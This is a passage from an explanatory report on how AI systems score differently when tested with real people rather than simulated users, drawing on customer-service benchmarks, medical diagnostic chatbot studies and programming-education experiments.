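A tester choosing a simulated user should look at the index's separate parts, because a model with a lower overall score can be better for a given purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 62.1, but Claude would be far better for forecasting success rates. The agent's success rate with Claude differed from its success rate with people by an average of 8 points across the difficulty levels, no more than the groups of people differed from one another. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the difference was 34 points. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the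 much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The agent succeeded less often with four smaller models specially trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the scripts, and one model sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer service agent. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained on real users' messages also lowered assistants' scores, and interprets the lower scores as a sign of realism. Both explanations may be right in different cases, but a low score alone is poor evidence that a simulated user is realistic, because a simulated customer that forgets what it wants to buy could also lower the score.

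Asking for more realistic behaviour did not help much. In a 50-task test, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and gave less information at the start, as people do, but it expressed too much uncertainty. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

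The human baseline has weaknesses too. The participants were role-playing, with no real money at stake. The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which a participant seemed to have followed the instructions poorly. In a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the filter tended to remove confused people, the agent's true success rate with the public would be lower than 63.6%, and the simulated users would overstate it by even more.

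Participants often disagreed with τ-bench about whether the agent had succeeded, and neither measure is enough on its own. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. They may have been wrong about some of these, since a customer who hears that a refund is on its way may not notice that the agent refunded the wrong item. In 33% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as successes, participants said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded, including some where it had correctly refused a request that broke the shop's rules.

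### What changes when only the simulated user changes

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with GPT-4o as the agent. The first changed only the model playing the customer on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking were in between. Each figure is an average of three runs that typically varied by one to four points, so the 9-point difference is unlikely to be only noise.

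This sensitivity persists with newer models. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports results for an agent running on GPT-5.5 with seven simulated users. The agent's average success over four kinds of task ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the shop tasks alone, its success rates with these two were 58.8% and 88.6%. GPT-5.4-mini also had the lowest score for playing its part faithfully, which probably explains some of the agent's lower success with it.

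In their second experiment, Seshadri and colleagues used real people and a different set of tasks. They first had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on every shop task. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants.

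That 45.2% isn't comparable with the 67.0% or 75.9% from the first experiment, because hard tasks make up a much larger share of the 18 tasks than of the full set. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rate was 67.8% on the full set and 50.0% on the 18 tasks. Of the 22.6-point difference between 67.8% and 45.2%, 17.8 points therefore come from the choice of tasks and only 4.8 from replacing the simulated user with people.

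That average difference is small partly because larger differences in opposite directions offset each other. On the three tasks where the agent had failed every time with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On the three where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Across all levels of success with the simulated user, the average size of the difference was 15.1 points.

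The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations would spend too much time correcting the agent's actions and too little on helping customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

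### Differences by dialect and age

The researchers recruited white Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black Americans who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with each group.

| Everyday English | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
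| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

The overall difference of 11.2 points remained clear after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups.

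The study does not show that dialect caused the difference, because the groups also differed in race and probably in other ways that the researchers did not measure. The groups' messages were about equally long and polite. The agent took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. The agent may have misunderstood their wording, but confirming that would require analyzing the messages. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

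Among speakers of Standard American English, people aged 55 and over did at least as well as the youngest group, so age alone did not have the effect that τ²-bench's flustered librarian might suggest. These results may understate the trouble older customers have with technical support, because shopping by chat is easier than repairing a phone's settings, and older people who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. Even so, a tester who writes a confused character to represent older customers may be testing a stereotype.

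The simulated user's 50.0% nearly matched the average for speakers of Standard American English but was more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the researchers had recruited only the first group, they would have seen almost no average bias. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city did not reliably fix such problems. It moved the simulation closer to participants from India and further from those in Kenya, and made almost no difference for those in Nigeria.

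### Whether the two studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the test too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found that they made the hardest tasks look harder than they were for people. These findings are compatible because the average success rate in both studies was higher with simulated users than with people, and an average over 165 tasks can be too high even if people do better on a few of them.

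The result on the hardest tasks is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4o had five attempts at each task. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is 20%, it will fail all five attempts about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. GPT-4o therefore probably failed some of the 0% tasks by chance, and would have succeeded on some of them in a new set of runs with the same simulated user. With human users, its success rate on these tasks could only have stayed at 0% or risen. In a rerun of the 18 tasks with a less polite simulated user, 11 moved to a different difficulty level, and chance may explain many of those moves too.

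Luck is a less convincing explanation for the fall in success rate from 60% to 39.0% on the moderately difficult tasks, though there were only three of them. It is also possible that simulated users underestimate success on some hard tasks. A model that misreads a script may misread it the same way on every run, while different people make different mistakes and some get it right.

The studies also used different agents, and Seshadri and colleagues compared people mainly with a single simulated user. The evidence that simulated users inflate agents' scores on average is reasonably strong for general-purpose models playing shop and airline customers. The pattern across levels of difficulty needs a larger test that uses one set of runs to sort tasks by difficulty and another to compare simulated users with people.

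### What simulated users are good for

The main advantage of simulated users is that they make experiments cheap to repeat. Barres and colleagues could run all their tasks once for about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated user. A developer can therefore test every new version of an agent, repeat each task often enough to measure its consistency, or change one thing about the customer and keep the rest the same. Simulated conversations can also uncover real faults, provided somebody checks what caused each failure. *J-tau* describes a way to do this for large numbers of failures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reads each failed conversation and classifies the fault as the agent's, the simulated user's or the test's.

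Comparisons between systems are usually safer than absolute scores, but they can also change with the simulated user. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of agents built from the same model. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. With GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default customer, the tie became a 10-point advantage for the team. They tried GPT-4.1 as the customer in only three combinations of model and task, so it is unclear how often changing the simulated user would change the result.

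Simulated users seem particularly unsuited to measuring whether people will trust an answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared them with 50 people from an earlier experiment, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up. When a mathematics assistant began confidently, people chose to use its answer 90.1% of the time. Four small models playing the person did so 0%, 5.2%, 9.9% and 94.8% of the time. Larger models did better, but even the closest missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. All of these models are now old, but until someone shows that newer ones make this choice as people do, testing whether users will rely on an answer requires real people.

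Simulated users may soon improve. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained to play users scored higher than Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on all four sets of conversations, although all three beat it on a separate test of social situations. As with ChatBench's trained simulated user, these results do not show that the simulation will work for a different service or group of users.

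### Checking a simulated user against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulated users and having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard ones. If the people's tasks are a random sample of the full set, their results can correct the simulated score:

estimated success with people = S_all + (H_sample − S_sample)

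S is the success rate with simulated users and H is the rate with people. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds on 72% of 200 tasks with a simulated user. On a random sample of 50 of those tasks, it succeeds 70% of the time with the simulated user and 58% with people. The estimated success rate with people on all 200 tasks is 72 + (58 − 70), or 60%.

With one person on each of the 50 tasks, the 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The correction makes the estimate more precise only if the agent tends to fail on the same tasks with people as with the simulated user, so testers should compare the results task by task as well as on average. If they choose equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, as Seshadri and colleagues did, they also need to reweight the results to match the mix of difficulty in the full set before applying the correction.

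A good check would also include:

- at least two agents, to see whether people and simulated users put them in the same order
- more than one simulated user, to see whether the conclusion depends on which model plays the customer
- enough people from each important group of customers to notice if the simulation works for some and fails for others
- separate sets of human conversations for improving the simulated user and for testing it

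Even this would compare the simulated user with people who are pretending. Participants in both human studies received a written account of what they wanted, and those in the study by Seshadri and colleagues also received their first line. Real customers describe their problems themselves, may not know which product they own, and can give up or ask for a human. A company could learn more by randomly assigning some consenting customers to the agent and others to its usual service, then counting how many problems were still solved a week later. The count should include customers who left the chat, because a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

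## Testing with members of the public: evidence from medicine

Medical studies come closest to a test with real customers, because some researchers have had people use a chatbot to ask about their own symptoms. Scores in these studies range from under 35% to 90%. Better models explain some of that range, but much of it comes from study design: whether the cases are real, how researchers learn the true diagnosis, whose answer they mark, and whom they compare it with.

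### Invented cases and people's own complaints

In a trial with invented cases, such as the Oxford trial, each participant reads about an illness and asks the model for help as if the illness were their own. The researchers know the right answer and can give the model the same case directly to get a model-alone score. They can also include a case such as a heart attack without putting anyone at risk.

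Participants given an invented case know only what is written in it. A participant asked whether the pain gets worse lying down has to guess if the case doesn't mention it, whereas someone in pain could lie down and find out. But an author who writes "stiff neck" has already told the participant that the neck matters. Invented cases can therefore make describing an illness either harder or easier than it is for real patients, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

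People who describe their own complaints supply real lay input, including facts that no case writer would think of. But most of them have ordinary illnesses, so a study needs very many people before researchers can draw conclusions about emergencies. The complaints also have no curated versions, so to calculate an interaction gap, researchers would have to pay a clinician to interview each person and write up the case.

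Testing a model on old hospital records is only partly realistic. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that included past cases from a Boston emergency department. An OpenAI reasoning model tried to diagnose them at three stages, from the patient's arrival to admission, and matched and often outperformed doctors. The illnesses were real, but hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written down what mattered, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would do with the patients' own accounts.

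### Five ways of holding the conversation

Breda and colleagues at Google ran the largest of these studies with people's own symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, they offered an experimental chatbot called SymptomAI to American users of the Fitbit fitness-tracker app. About 40,000 people enrolled without pay, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot, all based on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

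| Version | How the model held the conversation |
|---|---|
| User-led | It kept to health topics and had no instructions to interview the user |
| Fixed questions | It asked standard questions about matters such as place, timing and severity, in at most six turns |
| Flexible questions | It covered the same ground in its own words and could skip what was irrelevant |
| Own questions, running list | It chose its questions and gave an updated list of possible diagnoses at every turn |
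| Own questions, final list | It chose its questions and gave a list only at the end |

A list counted as correct if its first five entries included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a health professional. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version, and each one was individually more accurate. The two versions that asked standard medical questions reached 77.51% accuracy, and the two that chose their own questions reached 72.07%, a difference that could be due to chance.

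The 27.57% could be a relative increase, which would put the user-led version's score at about 59%, or a difference in percentage points, which would put it at about 47%. Either way, this is some of the best evidence that fact-finding matters with real people, because the study assigned people to the two versions at random.

The model's questions did not always elicit the facts needed for a diagnosis. In one conversation that the study's doctors rated as poor, the user began with "Fatigue". The model asked how long it had lasted, whether it was constant, how severe it was and what else was wrong. The user answered "Headache". The model then asked five questions about the headache, and the user went back to the fatigue, which had lasted about a year. The user reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid, but there was never enough information in the conversation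 to support it.

The study may have excluded conversations worse than this one. Only 1,228 people, or 9% of those who completed a conversation, had both a usable conversation and a usable diagnosis. A conversation counted as usable if the user wrote at least ten words and a Gemini model classified it as able to support a plausible diagnosis. This filter is reasonable for comparing diagnoses, but it removes people who told the chatbot too little, whose failures are a large part of what a test with the public should measure.

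The filter also weakens the randomized comparison because it was applied after random assignment. If the user-led version produced more conversations with too little information to judge, the filter removed some of its worst failures, and interviewing helps more than the measured difference. But interviewing helps less than measured if long interviews drove away people with vague complaints, since those who stayed were easier to diagnose.

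Three experienced family doctors judged 517 of the conversations. For each conversation, two of them read the transcript with the model's suggestions removed, and each wrote a list of five diagnoses. The third doctor ranked their lists and the model's without knowing who had written them, and put the model's first in more than half of the conversations, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

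The model's list also contained the reported diagnosis more often than the doctors' lists did, with an odds ratio of 2.56. In a paired comparison like this one, the ratio is based only on conversations where just one of the two lists contained the diagnosis. The model's list was the correct one in about 72% of those (2.56 ÷ 3.56). The doctors did about as well as the model when they felt confident in their own lists, but worse when they were unsure.

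These doctors could not question the patient and had to work from an interview that the model had conducted. They might have asked different questions. Breda and colleagues expect this to have had little effect, partly because the model still did better than the doctors in conversations that the doctors considered complete. That answers part of the objection, but doctors are used to examining patients, so working from any transcript puts them at a disadvantage. The comparison is good evidence that the model interprets conversations with laypeople well, but much weaker evidence that it could replace a consultation.

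Breda and colleagues later gave the same transcripts to newer and larger Gemini models, which did only slightly better. Better reasoning therefore seems to add little once a conversation is over. The newer models might have asked better questions during the conversations, but finished transcripts can't be used to test that.

Gemini also scored 91.5% on 50 vignettes written for testing symptom checkers, compared with 72.6% for the 1,228 Fitbit users. This 19-point difference doesn't measure an interaction gap, because the cases were different and the vignettes had indisputable answers. Accuracy also depends on the mix of illnesses. Among the Fitbit users, it was 89.6% for mental health conditions and 60.0% for hormonal, metabolic and kidney disorders.

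### Finding out what was really wrong

An invented case has a correct answer because its author chose one. With real patients, researchers need a reference diagnosis, which may be wrong. SymptomAI relied on the diagnoses participants said a professional had given them. Some participants will have misremembered theirs, and Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters end in a diagnostic error.

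Suppose the model's list contains the true condition with probability a, and the reference diagnosis is wrong with probability e. When the reference is wrong, the list contains that same wrong diagnosis with probability m. If the two kinds of error are otherwise unrelated,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + m × e

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and 12% of the reference answers are wrong. If the model lists the same mistake in 30% of the cases where the reference is wrong (m = 0.3), it appears to be right 74% of the time. If it does so in 90% of them (m = 0.9), it appears to be right 81% of the time. Errors in the reference can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is. They are more likely to make it look better when doctors and the model both tend to mistake a rare illness for a common one that resembles it.

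Participants may also know the diagnosis before they describe the illness. Some Fitbit users had already seen a professional. Breda and colleagues checked their results on 1,509 people from a general survey panel, all diagnosed with a recent illness, and found an accuracy of 77.7%. The researchers asked them to describe their symptoms as they would have before seeing the doctor, but someone who has since learned that they had gallstones may describe the pain after fatty meals better than they would have at the time. The panel members also filled in a survey instead of talking to the chatbot, so the result does not show that the conversations would work as well with people outside the Fitbit group.

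Brodeur and colleagues took more care to establish each patient's diagnosis in their clinic study. One hundred adults with an upcoming urgent appointment at a Boston primary care practice first chatted with AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE questioned them, summarised the information it had gathered so that they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on the most reasonable diagnosis.

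For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. It was among the first three in 75% and came first in 56%. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. In three cases, though, the doctor added a clarification or correction, such as pointing out that an operation AMIE had described as upcoming had already happened.

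Even this careful reference was not fully independent of the chatbot, because the clinic's doctors were sent the conversation, including AMIE's suggestions, before they saw the patient. Doctors who had been able to read it returned 44 surveys, and in 57% of these they reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. A doctor may adopt a plausible suggestion and enter it in the records used to judge whether AMIE was right. This is most worrying for the 52 patients whose diagnosis no test confirmed. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for them than for the 46 with a confirming test. That would be expected if its suggestions had influenced the doctors, but the difference could also be due to chance, or to illnesses that need no tests being easier to recognise.

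The patients were a favourable group. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints and required a laptop or desktop computer. The patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and they knew that a doctor was watching. Still, they were sick people describing their own illnesses, and two of them wanted help with something other than the complaint in their appointment record, a mismatch that role-players following a script would not have produced.

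The real patients also gave AMIE lower ratings than actors playing patients had given an older version, particularly for trust. They rated it lower than doctors did on all four qualities that both groups judged, including empathy.

### Whose answer to mark

The score depends on how many of the model's suggestions are counted. SymptomAI's first suggestion was right for 43.2% of the Fitbit users with a diagnosis, and one of its first five was right for 72.6%. Neither figure is an assisted score, because Breda and colleagues did not record what users believed or did after reading the list. In the top-five figure, a user who saw the right diagnosis on the list but settled on a wrong one still counts as a success for the model.

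SymptomAI's higher number does not contradict the Oxford trial's figure of under 34.5%, because the Oxford figure was for the conditions that participants themselves identified. If every Fitbit user had believed the first suggestion, 43.2% would have agreed with their doctor. A single system could produce both results if it often listed the right condition but people could not pick it out.

Other differences between the studies could also have raised SymptomAI's score. Its users described real symptoms, most used a version that interviewed them, and the filter removed the least detailed conversations. Nobody can tell from the two totals how much each difference contributed. Researchers could find out with little extra work by recording the model's list and then asking users, before they close the chat, what they think is wrong and what they plan to do.

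Tests should score what people plan to do separately from whether they identify the condition. Someone who mistakes a blood clot in the calf for a pulled muscle but sees a doctor that evening is in less danger than someone who correctly suspects a clot and decides to wait until Monday. However, people can easily overstate their plans in an invented case, because choosing the emergency department costs them nothing, while a real visit may cost a day's wages and a large bill. To learn what people actually do, researchers have to contact them later or, with permission, check their records.

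A single decision may also be too narrow a measure of how a chatbot helps. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries of their use of language models for four weeks. They used the models to weigh up and question their doctors' recommendations, prepare for appointments, make sense of medical terms and find comfort. A trial that scores only the diagnosis would miss most of these uses, as well as any harm from a chatbot that persuades someone to reject good treatment. The diaries show what is worth measuring, but the study had too few volunteers and no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether the patients were better off.

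Experts may be poor judges of whether a reply would be clear and useful to a patient, though some researchers rely on them to save money. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two doctors and two people without clinical training rated the replies of two AI systems on 40 emergency cases built from hospital records. The two groups' ratings barely agreed, with correlations of 0.13 for one system and −0.12 for the other. On a six-point scale, the lay raters scored one system's trustworthiness almost a full point lower than the doctors did. Scores from a standard readability formula also had almost no relation to how clear the doctors found the text.

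The only two lay raters also co-wrote the paper, so they hardly represent the public. They also read finished replies instead of asking for help themselves. But if even they judged the replies so differently from doctors, expert approval is a poor substitute for asking patients what they understood.

### Choosing the comparison group

Neither SymptomAI nor the clinic study measured uplift. SymptomAI compared versions of a chatbot with one another and the chatbot's lists with doctors' lists. In the clinic study, every patient used AMIE, so it remains unclear whether the patients gained anything from the chat. Raters who did not know which plans came from AMIE judged its diagnoses and treatment plans to be about as good overall as the clinic doctors', although the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. This comparison favours the doctors, who examined the patient, read the records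 and, in most cases, saw AMIE's interview.

Many people already ask chatbots about their health, and search engines show AI-written answers, so it has become harder to define what people would do without a new product. Comparing the product's users with a control group barred from using any AI measures what the technology adds in total, while comparing them with people left to their own habits measures what the new product adds. The second difference will normally be smaller, so a company that reports the total as its product's contribution will overstate the product's value.

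Small differences require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ in the share of people who get a case right, with the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people who each do one case. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 384 people per group, or 768 in total. A rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 per group. With invented cases, nearly everyone who takes part supplies a result. With real complaints, if only 9% of participants ended up with a usable diagnosis, as in SymptomAI, the researchers would need about 8,700 people to be left with 768.

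### Users with medical training

People who already know some medicine can do much better with a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 German medical students to use ordinary sources, such as search engines and medical websites, either alone or with ChatGPT-4o. Each student diagnosed three written cases of joint or autoimmune disease. Students with the model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without it. The model's own first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time. The uplift was therefore 45 points, and the interaction gap was about −6 points.

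The researchers gave the students a set prompt and told them to enter the complete case, and anyone who left something out had to do it again. The trial therefore tested only how people use a model's answers to curated input, not how they decide what to tell it. These students used the answers well. When the model was right, they rejected its advice and ended up wrong in only 8 of 73 cases.

The measured uplift is probably somewhat too high. Students in the ChatGPT group answered each case with ordinary sources and then again with the model, so they got a second attempt that the control group didn't. They may also have been stronger to begin with. Before using the model, 73.5% of them correctly diagnosed a case of rheumatoid arthritis, compared with 55.9% of the control group.

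In that same case, the students' accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9% after they saw ChatGPT's advice, a drop that the average hides. The patient was 20 years old, but ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and it gave the right diagnosis only 17.6% of the time. Two students who had chosen correctly asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their own answer. Most people without medical training would not think to check this.

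The students' lead over the model came entirely from this case. The published percentages imply that on the other two cases, ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68, while the students were right 61 times. Medical knowledge kept some students from accepting a wrong answer, but a few still failed to use correct ones. With only three cases, a different choice of diseases could easily have reversed the sign of the interaction gap.

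### Simulated patients that answer every question

The most impressive medical scores come from tests without patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). The agents propose and debate diagnoses, and decide which questions to ask and which tests to order.

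An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how this is possible on paper. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave the system or a doctor only a short summary of each. A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the rest of the case and revealed a finding only when specifically asked for it. The benchmark also added up the cost of visits and tests, which discourages ordering everything.

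MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. General doctors diagnosed 22% without help and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. Specialists or teams would normally handle cases like those in the journal, but the study included neither, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The same report attributes much of the system's progress to better underlying models, and says GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

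This tests fact-finding, but the input is still very different from what a layperson would supply. The gatekeeper answers from a published case that experts have already investigated, so it can report a biopsy result in exact terms. A patient at home has no biopsy to report and can't order one. A high score shows that a system can direct an investigation when every answer is reliable, which is closer to a doctor's situation than to a patient's.

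The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose primary care practice tested AMIE. If the hospital's staff enter the findings, the study could show whether the system helps doctors without showing how well it works with a patient typing alone.

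## Choosing what counts as success: evidence from tutoring and programming classes

Students usually need to solve the next problem alone, whereas a patient who gets good advice from a chatbot doesn't need to be able to diagnose the illness alone next time. A test that counts only correct answers can therefore give a high score to a chatbot that does the student's work.

Researchers who test a model on learners can measure the share of exercises that students get right while they have access to the model (the assisted score). They can also measure how well the same students do later without the model, compared with students who never had it. Or they can ask experienced teachers to judge the quality of the teaching, such as by saying whether they would have sent the model's messages themselves.

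These measures can conflict. A chatbot that writes out the full solution raises task success but may teach the student nothing, and a 14-year-old may not understand a hint that teachers rate highly. Task success is still the right measure for someone who only wants the result, such as a shop owner who needs one spreadsheet formula.

### Beginners asking for code

Task success is easy to measure in programming because a computer can run the code and check it. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 students at three American institutions who had taken a single programming course. Each student tried to get Codex, an OpenAI model released in 2021, to write working Python code for 8 of 48 first-course problems.

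The screen showed the name of a function and a few inputs with their correct outputs. For one function, the list [2, 2, 2] and the number 3 should give [8, 8, 8]. The researchers left out a written description of the function because students could have copied its wording. Each student described the function in English, Codex wrote the code, and the website tested it. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or move on, but could not edit the code.

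Students got working code on 24% of their attempts and eventually solved 57% of their problems. One student succeeded only after 32 attempts. The researchers had already checked that Codex could solve every problem from some English description, so its model-alone score would have been close to 100% and the interaction gap about 43 points. This scoring is generous to the model because each problem needed only one description that worked.

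Codex scored 46% on HumanEval, the most common Python benchmark at the time. Some HumanEval problems are deliberately confusing and much harder than the students' problems, so the students' 57% does not mean that they got more out of Codex than the benchmark's expert authors did. The students had to spot the pattern in the examples before they could describe the function, which is harder than describing one they already had in mind. But the website told them whether the code worked, which beginners at home would have to find out for themselves.

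In *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from 1,749 descriptions that 80 students wrote in this experiment, and tested 12 models on it. Two experienced teachers removed failed descriptions that didn't clearly show the student had understood the problem. The table gives the percentage of attempts on which each of four models wrote working code.

| Model | HumanEval | Students' descriptions that worked with Codex after earlier failures | Descriptions on which students gave up after several attempts |
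|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.1 | 47.4 | 13.9 |
| Phi-1 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 9.6 |
| Code Llama Python 34B | 53.3 | 64.7 | 11.7 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 30.4 | 51.7 | 7.7 |

Phi-1 and Code Llama were 2 points apart on HumanEval but 28 points apart on the students' successful descriptions. Babe and colleagues suggest that Phi-1's textbook-style training data prepared it for prompts written by experts but not by beginners. StarCoderBase had the lowest HumanEval score of the four but did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-1 on the successful descriptions.

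The ranking of models seems to reverse between HumanEval and StudentEval, which ChatBench did not find. The wording may not be the cause, because the two benchmarks use different problems as well as different writers. Running expert descriptions of StudentEval's 48 problems through every model would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the problems.

All of these models are obsolete, but the students' descriptions are still useful for studying what beginners leave out.

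### Missing information or the wrong words

Many of the students believed that Codex looked for keywords, and some concluded that they needed to sound more like programmers. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on the same descriptions. For 12 technical concepts, they replaced the terms with others that students use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and left the rest of the description unchanged. They had two sizes of Llama 3.1 write code from each version 200 times.

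Replacing students' non-standard terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the pass rate. Some swaps in the other direction lowered it, mostly where the new word means something else to a programmer. Examples include calling a list a "set", which is a separate data type in Python, and asking a function to "print" a result instead of returning it.

Lucchetti and colleagues then looked at missing information. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the facts a description needed, which they called clues, and tracked them through 303 sequences of attempts. One problem's function adds up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained the multiplication and the tax correctly, but the code failed until the student added that the result should have no more than two decimal places.

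Students' final descriptions worked 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", although some of those successes came from students who typed in the answers to the visible tests, or from function names that revealed the missing clue.

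The evidence against wording as the cause of failure is stronger than the evidence for missing information. Lucchetti and colleagues changed the wording experimentally, but they did not add missing clues to failed descriptions and run them again. Students who included every clue may also have written better descriptions in other ways. The teachers also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful descriptions contained, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the clues were chosen.

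Still, the students' revisions fit the same explanation. Some students went in circles, changing the description but getting code that failed in a way they had already seen. They eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Three-quarters of their edits while going in circles only reworded or trimmed the description, and most of the students who stopped going in circles did so by adding a clue or more detail.

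### Near-perfect scores with newer tools

Two studies at the University of Auckland come closest to a repeat with newer models, and both report much higher task success. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which engineering students in a first programming course did a similar task with GPT-4o mini, this time with the option of holding a conversation with the model. Of the 920 students who tried the three easier problems, 887 solved them all. In a harder set, 876 of 916 solved at least one problem, which was all they needed for the marks.

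Leaving out details was still the most common fault in the first prompts that failed, but the number of faults in a prompt barely correlated with how many messages the student then needed (correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.19). This may be partly because the researchers counted some details as missing even though the tests did not require them, such as the names of a function's inputs. Testers who count omissions should therefore separate details the model can safely fill in from those it can't.

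*Commenting with Copilot* (Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,161 second-year students from 2023 to 2026. The students used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to reproduce three short Java programs by writing only comments. In 3,458 of 3,483 cases (99.3%), the student ended up with code that passed every test, after an average of about three submissions.

The students had a week, unlimited attempts and a screenshot of the finished program, so they could describe it line by line without working out what it needed to do. Giacaman and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in all four years, so the easier set-up probably explains more of the difference from 57% than better models do.

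The 99.3% score is also weak evidence of what the students learned, because the study included no later test without Copilot. About half of the students who wrote a reflection (576 of 1,158) mentioned that relying too much on such tools can weaken learning, although the assignment had asked them about dangers. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 beginners and found that understanding code written by a model was a barrier in itself, so a student can hand in a correct program without understanding it.

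The assisted score is a reasonable way to grade students in a course on directing a code model, but a poor way to grade them in a course on writing or reading code. Many of Pădurean and colleagues' students thought they were learning to direct a model.

### Better practice, worse exam

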